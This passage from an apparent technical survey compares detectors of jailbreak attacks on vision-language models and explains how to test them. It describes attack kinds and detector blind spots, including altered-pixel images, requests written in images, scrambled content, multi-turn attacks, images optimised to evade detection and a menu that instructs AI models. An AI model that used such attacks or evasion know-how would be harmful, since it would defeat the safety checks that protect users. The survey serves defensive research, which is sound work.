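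$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(E_i^{\text{altered}} - E_i^{\text{clean}}\right), \qquad \text{score}(x) = E(x)\cdot\frac{D}{\|D\|}$$

The score measures how far a new input lies along this direction. The threshold is the average score of all the training inputs, clean and altered.

In an invented example with two numbers per state, the clean states are (1, 2) and (3, 1), and their altered versions are (4, 6) and (6, 5). Both differences are (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). The clean inputs score 2.2 and 2.6 and the altered ones 7.2 and 7.6, so the threshold is 4.9. A new input with state (5, 3) scores 5.4, so the detector flags it.

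Both images in a pair come with the same text, so the average difference cannot reflect the topic of the request. This prevents the detector from learning to treat certain subjects as suspicious.

A direction learned on one model does not fit another directly, because the two models use different coordinates. To transfer it, Huang and colleagues ran 5,000 harmless inputs through both models and fitted a linear map between the two sets of states. This lets an operator detect attacks on a second model without having any examples of attacks on it. The table gives the accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 50:

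| Test set | LLaVA, own direction | LLaVA, direction from MiniGPT-4 | MiniGPT-4, own direction | MiniGPT-4, direction from LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (harmful requests) | 84.4 | 64.3 | 99.4 | 77.8 |
| D-corpus (derogatory sentences) | 94.0 | 69.4 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
| Harm-Data (harmful requests) | 71.0 | 74.7 | 100.0 | 97.1 |

With each model's own direction, accuracy averaged 83.1% on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4. A check on LLaVA took 0.14 seconds. The low figure for LLaVA on Harm-Data comes mostly from the threshold. The detector caught only 43.0% of the altered images there, although their scores were mostly higher than those of the clean ones. A different threshold would have caught 87.6%, but Huang and colleagues found it by looking at the test data, which an operator would not have in advance.

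Transfer worked much better from LLaVA to MiniGPT-4 than from MiniGPT-4 to LLaVA. For LLaVA on HH-RLHF, the reported precision and recall imply that the transferred direction flagged about half of the clean images, which would make it unusable as an alarm. The linear map was still necessary, because accuracy on LLaVA without it was between 50.9% and 53.8%, barely better than guessing.

Fainter changes were also harder to detect, which gives an advantage to attackers who can succeed with very small ones. In the main dataset, each pixel value can change by up to 32/255 of its range. In a smaller test on LLaVA with 100 samples per setting, the detector caught 70% of altered images at a limit of 16/255, 89% at 64/255 and 98% with no limit.

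### JailNeurons: the neurons that keep the model from refusing

Gan and colleagues looked for the part of the model that an attack uses to prevent a refusal. They took successful attacks and asked which neurons they would have to switch off to make the model say "Sorry". A neuron here is one number in a layer's output, and LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,096 per layer.

For each layer, the group learned a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every neuron. The mask multiplies the layer's output $o$ by $(1-m)$, so a neuron with a mask value of 1 is fully off. Training minimises

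$$\lambda\|m\|_1 + L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(m,x),\ \text{“Sorry”}\big).$$

The second term is small when the model gives "Sorry" a high probability. The first term penalises the total amount of masking, which limits the mask to the neurons that matter most. Neurons with a mask value above a cutoff (0.4 for LLaVA) are called "JailNeurons" and make up less than 2% of all neurons.

The masks are used only to choose the JailNeurons. During detection, the model runs normally, and the detector reads these neurons' values at regularly spaced layers (every fifth layer in LLaVA). It combines the values into one list for a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary. In LLaVA, the detector uses fewer than 600 values from seven layers, out of 28,672 in those layers.

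Selecting JailNeurons greatly reduced false alarms. Gan and colleagues trained several versions of the detector on JailBreakV, a mixed collection of attacks, and on benign examples from MM-Vet. On ordinary text-only prompts, which resembled neither set of training data, the version with JailNeurons had an FPR of 1.9%, compared with 44.2% for the version with all neurons and 62.6% for the version with principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data.

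With a false positive rate of at most 5% on MM-Vet, the full detector caught 99.7% of JailBreakV attacks on LLaVA and all attacks from FigStep, a set of images with harmful requests written in them. It caught 94.2% of JAMLLM attacks, which use altered pixels, on LLaVA and 85.3% on Janus-Pro. JAMLLM is the clearest test of unseen attacks, because JailBreakV includes attacks made with FigStep's method. A detector trained only on FigStep caught 52.4% of JAMLLM attacks on LLaVA.

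False alarms were far more common on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On LLaVA, the FPR was 17.0% on XSTest and 39.0% on OR-Bench, another set of pseudo-malicious prompts. The detector sometimes flagged even a request to list key events of the Second World War. Gan and colleagues regard these datasets as stress tests that poorly reflect everyday use. That is reasonable for most users, but a historian or a nurse may routinely ask such questions.

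The results also depended on the refusal word used to select neurons. In Janus-Pro, accuracy on ordinary text prompts fell from 95.6% with "sorry" to 72.2% with "unfortunately".

To check that the neurons take part in jailbreaks, Gan and colleagues switched them off during 500 successful attacks. Switching off one layer's JailNeurons raised the probability of "Sorry" in LLaVA from almost zero to between 25% and 46%. Switching off five times as many random neurons had almost no effect. The group had selected the JailNeurons for exactly this effect, which weakens the comparison. A test across datasets is more convincing. Switching off neurons that the method had found with JailBreakV but not with JAMLLM still raised the probability of "Sorry" on JAMLLM attacks to between 18% and 30%.

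The group also tested images optimised both to jailbreak the model and to avoid detection. The detector caught 90.3% of images from the strongest version of this attack they found, though a more determined attacker might do better.

An operator who fine-tunes a model may be able to keep using the same JailNeurons. After Gan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-8B to work with screenshots, at least 80% of its JailNeurons in each layer they examined had also been JailNeurons in the original model. They did not test whether the old detector still worked. Safety training on FigStep attacks had a larger effect, roughly halving the number of JailNeurons.

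### What each detector is likely to miss

HiddenDetect's score depends on the model's tendency to refuse, and a jailbreak succeeds by preventing refusal, so the signal should be weakest for the most effective attacks. Some signal remains because a model can detect that a request is harmful and still answer it. Wei and colleagues found that many answers to successful jailbreaks contained safety warnings. In their analysis of LLaVA's hidden states, the main axis of variation separated harmful requests from harmless ones, whether or not the model refused. HiddenDetect can pick up some of this distinction because its word list includes words such as "dangerous".

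Wei and colleagues drew this conclusion mainly from requests with openly harmful text. When only the picture shows the danger, a model may identify the hazard but fail to use it in its safety verdict, as happened in tests by Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues. If someone asks "Can I stand beyond the railing?" with a picture of a cliff edge, a model that makes this mistake may produce little refusal signal for HiddenDetect to measure.

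A refusal signal can also appear when there is no harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* presents evidence that text models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that a model may represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it. A detector based on refusal would then flag a harmless request, which may partly explain HiddenDetect's lower scores on XSTest. Reading only the last token also loses some information. According to *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, the refusal pattern in text models appears at important earlier tokens too.

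It is uncertain what NEARSIDE's direction represents. RADAR leaves out altered images that failed to jailbreak the model, so the direction could reflect the changed pixels, the model's tendency to give a harmful answer, or both. Including those images would help settle this. If the direction mainly reflects changed pixels, NEARSIDE will miss a harmful request written on a whiteboard or an unaltered photograph of a weapon. Huang and colleagues tested neither case and present the method as a detector for the altered images in their study. Operators should assume it misses other attacks until testing shows otherwise.

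JailNeurons covers more kinds of attack, but it assumes that the model would refuse without the attack's interference. If the model does not detect the danger, or never learned to refuse that kind of request, there is no suppressed refusal to find. The detector can also miss attacks that work through different neurons. In LLaVA, the neurons found with FigStep included only 12% of those found with JAMLLM, compared with 48% of those found with JailBreakV. The low overlap with JAMLLM is consistent with the detector's poor results on that attack after training on FigStep alone.

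The restaurant menu with an instruction to recommend the soup would probably get past all three, since it contains no altered pixels and no request the model would refuse. To catch this kind of injection, a detector needs injections in its training data, as SALLIE had.

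## Choosing training data so that the detector recognises new attacks

Attackers keep finding new methods, so the training data will never include every attack that the detector must catch. Developers can handle this in two main ways. They can train the detector only on benign inputs and have it flag whatever looks unusual, or they can also include known attacks, hoping that new attacks will resemble them more than they resemble ordinary requests.

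Benign inputs are plentiful, and a detector trained only on them cannot overfit to past attacks. However, it may also flag harmless inputs that are unusual.

### JailDAM: a memory of unsafe concepts

*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a written policy instead of examples of attacks. GPT-4o generates concepts from the policy's rules for each category of harmful content, such as "unauthorized access" and "data breaches" for privacy violations. CLIP, an image-and-text encoder, turns each concept into a vector, and these vectors form the detector's memory.

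CLIP also encodes the text and the image of each new input, and the detector compares both with the memory:

$$Z = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{E(x)\,P^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $E(x)$ is the vector for the text or the image, $P$ is the memory and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The softmax turns the similarities into positive numbers that add up to 1, so $Z$ is a profile of the unsafe concepts closest to the input. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it, learns to rebuild the profiles of benign inputs. Its error in rebuilding a new profile is the risk score.

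In an invented example with three concepts, a holiday photograph has the profile (0.36, 0.32, 0.32) because it isn't close to any of them. A photograph of a weapon has the profile (0.77, 0.115, 0.115). An autoencoder that has only learned flat profiles might reconstruct the weapon photograph's profile as (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), with a mean squared error of about 0.068, while its error on the holiday photograph would be close to zero.

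JailDAM also changes its memory while in use. When an input is not very similar to anything in the memory, the system replaces the least-used concept with a vector for the part of the input that the memory did not cover. This is meant to help the detector recognise new kinds of attack without retraining.

Hua and colleagues report that JailDAM's overall AUROC was 0.955 on three common sets of attacks, all new to the detector, compared with 0.805 for HiddenDetect. The benign test inputs came from MM-Vet, which also supplied the training data.

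### Learning to Detect: unusual patterns across layers

In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) present Learning to Detect (LoD), a two-stage detector that uses an autoencoder on information from the protected model's hidden states.

First, it trains a linear classifier at each layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using the last input token. The training data consists of 100 harmless questions and 100 openly harmful requests, with generated pictures to match. The classifier at layer $l$ gives the probability

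$$C_l = \text{sigmoid}(w_l \cdot h_l + b_l)$$

that the request is unsafe. LoD keeps the layers where the classifier is at least 90% accurate on validation data, which reduces each input to a short list of probabilities. An autoencoder then learns to rebuild the lists of 320 safe inputs, and its squared error on a new list is the risk score.

LoD is therefore not strictly a benign-only detector, because its classifiers need harmful requests for training, though not ones that an attacker has disguised or optimised. Liang and colleagues found that attacks lower the probabilities, but not to the level of safe inputs, so the intermediate layers still show traces of the harmful request.

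They tested LoD on six attacks that were absent from its training data. The average AUROC was 0.982 on LLaVA-1.6, 0.984 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.971 on CogVLM. HiddenDetect averaged between 0.775 and 0.829 on the same tests. Performance at a strict threshold was much less even, as the results for LLaVA show:

| Attack | AUROC | Attacks caught at a 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| HADES (generated and altered images) | 0.999 | 98.0% |
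| VAJM (altered pixels) | 0.996 | 79.7% |
| FC-Attack (flowcharts) | 0.990 | 47.7% |
| UMK (altered pixels and text) | 0.976 | 22.3% |
| JOOD (unusual transformations) | 0.967 | 44.3% |
| MML (scrambled content) | 0.965 | 0.0% |

A few high-scoring benign inputs could explain the MML result. The test had 400 benign inputs, so a 1% FPR allows four false alarms. If five benign inputs score above every MML attack, the detector catches none of the attacks at that FPR, even though the attacks outscore nearly all the other benign inputs. In one case Liang and colleagues examined, a request to write Python code for a similar figure scored higher than an MML attack. LoD also caught no MML attacks at this FPR on the other two models.

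The choice of benign test data also made a large difference. An earlier version of the work, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), reports an average AUROC of 0.9999 on all three models when the benign inputs came from SEED-Bench, a set of questions about images. With the same attacks but benign inputs from MM-Vet2, an extended version of MM-Vet, the averages were 0.968 to 0.982.

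### SelfGuard: altered benign examples

A developer can also make imitation attacks out of benign inputs. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) alters ordinary image-text pairs in three ways, starting with pairs such as a photograph of a dog and the question "What breed is this dog?"

- **Mismatch.** The system attaches a question from another pair, changes "dog" to something absent from the picture, or covers the dog.
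- **Toxic content.** It adds a short description of a harmful concept to the question and a small word or phrase for the same concept to the image. The concepts come from a memory like JailDAM's.
- **Disguise.** It wraps the question in a template that tries to manipulate the response, and may add a distracting phrase to the image.

SelfGuard encodes each image-text pair with CLIP and learns a score for each kind of alteration. For mismatch, a small classifier estimates the probability that the image and text do not belong together. For toxic content, an autoencoder rebuilds the input's profile over the harmful concepts, and the reconstruction error serves as the score, as in JailDAM. Training also pushes the rebuilt profiles of benign inputs towards a flat distribution and trains the system to identify which concept it inserted.

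The disguise score comes from contrastive learning, which teaches a system which inputs to treat as similar. The system makes harmless variations of each pair, for instance by cropping the picture or paraphrasing the question. Training keeps the original close to these variations and away from the disguised versions. If $s^+$ is the similarity to a harmless variation and $s^-$ the similarity to a disguised one, the score is

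$$S_{\text{disguise}} = -\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+e^{s^-}}$$

which is high when the input looks more like the disguised version. The risk score is a weighted sum:

$$E = \alpha S_{\text{mismatch}} + \beta S_{\text{disguise}} + \gamma S_{\text{toxic}}$$

The system learns the weights during training. If each weight were 0.5, for example, an ordinary question with scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 would have a weighted sum of 0.3, and an attack with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 would have a weighted sum of 0.9.

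Combining the three scores works much better than using any one alone. On three sets of attacks, the mismatch score alone had AUROCs of 0.875 to 0.916, while the combination had AUROCs of 0.977 to 0.982. On five newer sets, SelfGuard scored between 0.963 and 0.986, and JailDAM scored between 0.853 and 0.927. SelfGuard also did well on images with optimised pixel changes, which look nothing like its own alterations. Its AUROC was at least 0.964 at every attack strength that Jing and colleagues tried, compared with at most 0.890 for JailDAM.

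The hardest test used SIUO, a dataset in which the image and the text are each safe alone but harmful together. SelfGuard's AUROC was 0.854, and JailDAM's was 0.585. HiddenDetect scored 0.657 with a 7-billion-parameter model but 0.402, worse than chance, with a 13-billion-parameter one. JailDAM probably scored low because it builds separate profiles for the image and the text, and neither is unsafe on its own.

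It is less clear why SelfGuard does better. Its mismatch classifier learns to recognise images and texts that do not belong together, but in dangerous combinations they often do. For example, a picture of a railing at a cliff edge goes naturally with the question "Can I stand beyond the railing?" A harder test would compare this input with the same picture and the question "Can I stand behind the railing?", so that the detector could not rely on a general difference in style between two datasets. A score of 0.854 also means that the detector ranks about one in seven malicious-benign pairs in the wrong order.

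Another test, by Jing and colleagues, has a similar problem. SelfGuard distinguished harmful from harmless requests written in images with an AUROC of 0.998, but all the harmless images came with the typed instruction "Answer the question in the image." FigStep, the source of the harmful images, has its own standard instruction, so the detector may have separated the two groups partly by the typed text.

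### Harmless inputs that look unusual

Hua and colleagues object that a detector trained only on benign data measures how far an input is from its training examples rather than whether the input is malicious. An input can be far from those examples because it is an attack or because it is about something new.

They tested this on JailDAM. They trained it on 80% of MM-Vet and first tested it on the remaining 20% together with attacks from MM-SafetyBench. Without retraining the detector, they then added two kinds of benign input it had not seen to the test: questions about medical images from the VQA-RAD dataset, and ordinary instructions with no image.

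| Benign test data | AUROC | Precision | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet only | 0.913 | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| MM-Vet, medical images and text-only instructions | 0.706 | 56.9% | 94.5% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Part of its fall occurs because a test with more benign inputs produces more false alarms, even if the detector is equally good on all of them. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of benign inputs, so its fall is better evidence that the detector is worse at telling malicious inputs from benign ones.

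The medical images caused most of the trouble. JailDAM's average error was 0.099 on MM-Vet, 0.158 on the attacks and 0.166 on the medical questions, so a threshold low enough to catch a typical attack would also flag a typical medical question. Its errors were lower on the text-only instructions.

Jing and colleagues found the same weakness in JailDAM when they rewrote MM-Vet questions to make them unusual but still harmless. The table shows the share of harmless inputs that each detector flagged:

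| Harmless input | HiddenDetect (7B) | JailDAM | SelfGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only loosely related to the image | 5.1% | 30.3% | 3.7% |
| Question with alarming words | 44.5% | 81.7% | 18.4% |
| Role-play instruction | 11.5% | 34.0% | 6.9% |
| Long, templated or multi-step question | 29.8% | 34.9% | 20.2% |

SelfGuard's imitation attacks seem to help, since they show the detector some differences that matter and some that do not. SelfGuard would still flag about one in five long or complicated questions, which few operators could accept. When Jing and colleagues trained it on MM-Vet and tested it on SEED-Bench, its AUROC fell only from 0.977 to 0.972. However, both datasets contain everyday questions about pictures, and switching to medical scans would be a much bigger change.

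LoD did better on unfamiliar subjects. Liang and colleagues gave it exam questions on art, computer science and mathematics. On LLaVA, the average scores were 0.03, 0.10 and 0.11, close to or below the 0.10 for MM-Vet2. Average scores for the attacks ranged from 0.48 to 0.90. This doesn't refute the objection, because LoD's classifiers were trained on harmful requests as well as harmless ones. The classifiers remove most of the information about an input's subject before the autoencoder receives it.

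Those classifiers are also the most important part of LoD. In the earlier version, replacing their probabilities with raw hidden states cut the average AUROC to between 0.151 and 0.483. Harmful examples were much less useful in the second stage. When Liang and colleagues also trained the autoencoder to reconstruct harmful requests poorly, the average AUROC rose slightly on two models and fell on the third. On all three models, detection of MML improved but detection of JOOD got worse.

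### RCS: distance from benign and malicious examples

As a remedy, Hua and colleagues propose Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), which measures an input's distance from known attacks as well as from benign examples. The method has three steps.

To choose a layer, RCS runs 100 pairs of prompts through the model. The prompts in each pair are almost identical, but one is safe and the other is not. For instance, one asks how to snipe the best deals on a shopping site and the other asks how to snipe a person there. Because the wording is so similar, a layer that separates the safe prompts from the unsafe ones is probably responding to safety rather than to topic or style.

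Each layer's score is the average of three rescaled measurements. The first is the width of the gap that a linear classifier can leave between the two groups of prompts. The second is the silhouette score, which is high when each prompt is much closer to its own group than to the other. The third is the distance between the groups' centres divided by their average spread. If the centres are 6 apart and the spreads are 2 and 4, the result is 6/3 = 2.

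This procedure chose layers 14 to 16 in LLaVA and 20 to 22 in Qwen2.5-VL. The layer scores correlated with actual detection performance at more than 0.8, and the analysis takes less than five minutes on one GPU. Carefully matched pairs help but are not essential. The top three layers in LLaVA were 17, 19 and 20 with random, unmatched prompts, and 16 to 18 with the detector's own training data, which includes images.

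**Learning a projection.** A small network reduces the last token's hidden state from about 4,000 numbers to 256. Its training minimises

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{dataset}} + \beta \max\big(0,\; m - \|\mu_{\text{benign}} - \mu_{\text{malicious}}\|\big)$$

The second term pushes the average benign input and the average malicious input at least a distance $m$ apart, and Hua and colleagues give it five times the weight of the first. The dataset term, $L_{\text{dataset}}$, keeps inputs from the same dataset together and inputs from different datasets apart. This preserves the variety within the benign class, so a question about code does not have to resemble a question about a holiday photograph to count as benign. Without the dataset term, the AUROC of one version of the detector on LLaVA fell from 0.969 to 0.892, and without the separation term it fell to 0.880.

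**Comparing distances.** The risk score is the distance to benign examples minus the distance to malicious ones:

$$s(x) = d_{\text{benign}}(x) - d_{\text{malicious}}(x)$$

RCS has two versions, which measure distance differently. One of them, K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD), relies on nearby labelled examples, as SALLIE does. It uses the distance to the 50th nearest example of each class, which makes it less sensitive to a few unusual examples.

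Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) treats each training dataset as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud with a centre $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes its spread. It uses the distance to the nearest benign cloud and the nearest malicious cloud:

$$D(z,\mu,\Sigma) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

This distance gives less weight to differences in directions where the data points are more spread out. An input can therefore be fairly far from the centre of a varied dataset and still count as typical of it.

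Suppose a hospital starts sending scans to a model whose detector was trained without any. In an invented example, a scan is at distance 0.9 from the benign examples and 1.2 from the malicious ones. RCS subtracts the second distance from the first, giving a score of −0.3, which is below a threshold of 0, so the scan passes. A benign-only detector with a limit of 0.6 flags the scan because 0.9 is over the limit. An attack might also be at distance 0.9 from the benign examples but only 0.4 from the malicious ones, so RCS gives it a score of 0.5 and flags it. The benign-only detector cannot distinguish the attack from the scan at any threshold, since both are at distance 0.9 from the benign examples.

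### The link to a likelihood ratio

Hua and colleagues also give a statistical argument for using both distances. Suppose an operator will accept an FPR of 1% and wants to catch as many attacks as possible. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best possible rule is to flag an input when the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{malicious})}{p(x \mid \text{benign})}$$

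is above a threshold. A benign-only detector can estimate only the denominator. A hospital scan may be rare among benign inputs and rarer still among attacks, in which case the ratio is low and the scan should pass.

MCD's score approximates this ratio. In the simplest case, with one benign and one malicious cloud of the same shape and size,

$$\log \Lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{\text{benign}}^2 - D_{\text{malicious}}^2\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{\text{benign}} - D_{\text{malicious}}\right)\left(D_{\text{benign}} + D_{\text{malicious}}\right).$$

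The last factor is positive, so MCD's score always has the same sign as $\log \Lambda$. If the distances for the hospital scan are Mahalanobis distances, $\log \Lambda$ is ½(0.81 − 1.44) = −0.315 and the ratio is about 0.73, which is slight evidence that the scan is benign.

The score does not match the ratio exactly. It leaves out the last factor, so the two can rank inputs differently, and real clouds differ in shape and size. KCD has a similar justification. Examples lie close together where the density is high, so a short distance to the 50th nearest attack suggests that attacks are common near the input.

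The lemma also assumes that the operator knows what malicious inputs look like. RCS has examples only of past attacks, so the argument gives no guarantee for a new attack that is unlike all of them.

### Results on held-out attacks

Hua and colleagues trained RCS on 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious inputs, some with images and some without. Almost everything in the test came from other datasets. The benign test inputs included harmless prompts with alarming words and photographs from VizWiz, which blind people took to ask questions about their surroundings. The attacks included images with altered pixels and images with harmful requests written in them, and neither kind appeared in the training data. These are the results for LLaVA:

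| Detector | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with a second autoencoder for attacks | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.901 | 79.9% | 16.8% |
| KCD, layer 16 | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| MCD, layer 16 | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |

The two JailDAM rows give the clearest comparison of training data. In the second, Hua and colleagues trained one autoencoder on benign inputs and another on attacks, and used the difference between their reconstruction errors as the score. The features still came from CLIP, so the large gain in AUROC is good evidence that training on both classes helps. At the chosen thresholds, though, the detector mainly improved by catching more attacks. The FPR hardly fell, although false alarms were the original complaint.

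A detector needs good features as well as labelled attacks. Hua and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on both classes using features from FLAVA, a general image-and-text encoder, and it reached an AUROC of only 0.617. KCD's AUROC at layer 16 fell from 0.977 to 0.727 when it used the average of all the tokens' hidden states instead of the last token's.

On Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, another open model, KCD and MCD had AUROCs between 0.925 and 0.981, but their FPRs were between 15.5% and 25.2%, which is far too high for everyday use. Results also varied between training runs. KCD's FPR on LLaVA averaged 10.1% over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points and a best result of 1.7%. Hua and colleagues think the projection would be more stable with more training examples.

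They also argue that an operator could set a stricter threshold, for an FPR below 1%, and still catch most attacks because RCS's AUROC is so high. That does not follow, since LoD had an AUROC of 0.965 on MML and caught none of those attacks at an FPR of 1%. An operator would have to measure how many attacks RCS catches at the stricter threshold.

### Which examples to collect

Developers should usually train on both benign and malicious inputs when they have access to hidden states. They need relatively few malicious examples. RCS used 1,000, and LoD used 100 harmful requests with no attack applied. The source of LoD's requests mattered little, since taking them from a different dataset changed the average AUROC by less than 0.015 on every model. With a closed model, SelfGuard is the strongest of the options here that train only on benign data, and an operator who has some recorded attacks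 could add a second autoencoder to JailDAM.

The variety of the benign examples deserves at least as much attention as the number of attacks. When Hua and colleagues let an algorithm group the training data for MCD, the best arrangement on LLaVA had eight benign groups and one malicious group. The improvement was small, and they did not use this arrangement in their main experiments because they had found it by looking at the test results. Still, the result fits what happened with the medical images. A hospital should include scans in the benign training data, and a software company should include screenshots of code, because public collections of everyday questions are not a substitute for either.

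The detector will still miss some new attacks. Hua and colleagues tested RCS on multi-turn attacks, in which individually harmless-seeming messages gradually lead to a harmful request. Both KCD and MCD failed to detect these attacks when the training data contained no examples of them. Adding just 5 to 10 examples improved detection greatly, and both methods still performed well on the older attacks. An operator who reviews suspicious conversations and retrains regularly could therefore learn to detect a new type of attack soon after noticing it, but the first few attacks would succeed unless another safeguard stopped them.

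## Testing a detector on realistic data

A detector's developer needs to know how many new attacks it will catch and how many ordinary requests it will flag. Published scores often predict neither well, because most tests draw their malicious and benign inputs from datasets that look very different.

### Why the usual test is too easy

Many published detection scores for image attacks rely on the same few datasets, with attacks from FigStep or MM-SafetyBench and benign inputs from MM-Vet. FigStep's images all show text in one layout on a plain background, and each comes with the same typed instruction. MM-Vet has varied pictures with questions such as "What is x in the equation?" A detector could get a perfect score on FigStep and MM-Vet by flagging FigStep's layout, but in use it would also flag a harmless shopping list in that layout.

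Hua and colleagues tested how well a detector could work with no information about harm. It used no attack examples, list of refusal words or learned projection. They ran 414 benign inputs from MM-Vet v2 through LLaVA and recorded the last token's hidden state at layer 16. A new input's risk score was its Mahalanobis distance from these benign examples. The test set combined the rest of MM-Vet v2, about 100 inputs, with attacks from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV.

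This detector reached an AUROC of 99.36%, higher than that of any published detector in the comparison. Its score measures only how much an input differs from MM-Vet, so a high AUROC on this test is weak evidence that a detector responds to harm.

Hua and colleagues also conclude that the hidden states of vision-language models contain strong information about safety. That may be true, but this experiment doesn't establish it. The same distance reached 0.977 with features from FLAVA, the general image-and-text encoder, which has no safety training to draw on. The table compares these results with the group's harder test, which mixes many sources of benign inputs and attacks:

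| Detector | Usual test (AUROC) | Harder mixed test (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Best detector with FLAVA features | 0.977 | 0.617 |
| JailDAM | 0.955 | 0.789 |
| GradSafe on LLaVA | 0.851 | 0.754 |
| HiddenDetect on LLaVA | 0.805 | 0.901 |

The FLAVA detector did far worse on the harder test than on the usual one, even though the version used on the harder test had the advantage of training on both benign and malicious examples. Its success on the usual test must have come mostly from differences between the datasets. HiddenDetect ranked last on the usual test but first on the harder one, so the usual test can also lead a developer to choose the wrong detector.

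Plain distance is also a useful baseline for other results. On attacks from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV, distance with FLAVA features scored 0.970, 0.982 and 0.991, about the same as SelfGuard. The benign test inputs were not identical, but such a small difference does not show that SelfGuard's more elaborate training helps on these datasets. SelfGuard's harder tests provide better evidence for it.

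Jing and colleagues ran one of those tests by changing the benign inputs. The attacks were FigStep images in which they varied the fonts, sizes and colours and covered parts of the text. The benign inputs were first ordinary MM-Vet questions, then harmless XSTest requests rendered as images in the same style. With the second set, HiddenDetect's AUROC on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA fell from 0.810 to 0.170. On the 13-billion-parameter version it fell from 0.967 to 0.592, and JailDAM's fell from 0.826 to 0.545.

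Part of the drop comes from wording, because XSTest's harmless requests contain alarming words by design. The second test therefore changed both the look and the wording of the benign images. Adding a third benign group, such as shopping lists and recipes drawn in FigStep's style, would separate the two effects.

### A test procedure

**A detector should be tested on types of attack it wasn't trained on.** If a developer splits a collection of attacks at random, close variants of the same attack end up in both the training and the test data. Hua and colleagues avoided this with JailBreakV by training on two families of attack and testing on a third. A developer should also check whether two datasets contain the same method under different names, as JailBreakV and FigStep do.

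The benign test data should include at least one source that the detector has never seen. Datasets can overlap, even when they are released separately. MM-Vet v2 contains all 218 items of the original MM-Vet plus 299 new ones, so a detector trained on v2 and tested on the original could be tested on its own training data. Jing and colleagues avoided this by training only on the new items and keeping the original 218 for testing.

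Testing a detector on benign inputs from one source is not enough, because its score can change with the source. When Liang and colleagues replaced the benign questions from SEED-Bench with questions from MM-Vet v2 and kept the same attacks, JailGuard's average AUROC on LLaVA fell from 0.729 to 0.481, slightly worse than chance. This is probably because SEED-Bench's questions are multiple-choice, while MM-Vet's are open, so the answers to altered copies can differ more. The same change raised HiddenDetect's average AUROC on Qwen2.5-VL from 0.676 to 0.816.

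**Match topic and style across the two classes.** Every kind of image in the malicious class should also appear in the benign class, with similar subjects and typed instructions. A small version of such a test could look like this:

| Kind of input | Benign | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Typed question about a photograph | "How can I make the item in the image?" with a wooden chair | The same question with a weapon |
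| Request written in an image | A whiteboard asking for a poem about rain | A whiteboard asking for instructions for a weapon |
| Safe parts, dangerous combination | "Can I stand behind the railing?" with a cliff edge | "Can I stand beyond the railing?" with the same picture |
| Altered pixels | A photograph with random noise of the same strength | A photograph with changes that produce a harmful answer |
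| Text from a third party | A menu that recommends the soup to diners | A menu that orders AI models to recommend the soup |

The detector cannot do well on this test by recognising photographs, written text or noise, because each appears in both the benign and malicious columns. The two columns cannot be matched perfectly, since a chair and a weapon differ in more ways than how dangerous they are. Including several chairs, tools and kitchen knives among the benign inputs would make it harder for the detector to succeed by recognising one object.

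A model may refuse an attack without a detector's help. Hua and colleagues found that this explained some of JailGuard's poor results on Qwen2.5-VL. JailGuard gives a prompt a low score when the model's answers to copies of it agree. For some altered-pixel attacks, the model refused nearly every copy, so the score was low and the test counted a miss, although the user would have received a refusal. JailGuard also missed attacks that succeeded on copy after copy, because those answers agreed too. These misses are more serious, and a developer should report them separately.

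JailGuard also produced false alarms on VizWiz, the set of photographs taken by blind people, because rotating a photograph can change the correct answer. A test with only well-framed pictures could have missed this problem.

**An evaluation should report each dataset separately, next to a baseline that uses only distance from the benign training examples.** If the baseline does as well as the detector, the test is too easy to show that the detector's other parts help. An average across datasets can also hide a complete failure. In the test with SEED-Bench, HiddenDetect had an average AUROC of 0.867 on LLaVA across five attacks. It scored above 0.93 on four of them but only 0.453 on MML, which scrambles the harmful content.

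### When the ranking is reversed

In the same test, GradSafe's AUROC on LLaVA was 1.000 for MML but 0.0563 for UMK, an attack that alters both the pixels and the text.

An AUROC near 0.06 is very different from random scoring. GradSafe separated UMK attacks from benign inputs well, but it gave the attacks the lower scores. Liang and colleagues had 400 of each, which form 160,000 pairs, and the attack had the higher score in only about 9,000 of them. The operator flags high scores, so almost any useful threshold would catch benign inputs before UMK attacks. At an FPR of 1%, GradSafe caught every MML attack and no UMK attacks.

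Reversing the score would raise the AUROC for UMK to 1 − 0.0563 = 0.944 but lower the AUROC for MML from 1 to 0, and an operator cannot know in advance which attack will come. If benign scores lie between those of the two attacks, the operator could flag both unusually high and unusually low scores. That rule would need a fresh test because the idea came from these results.

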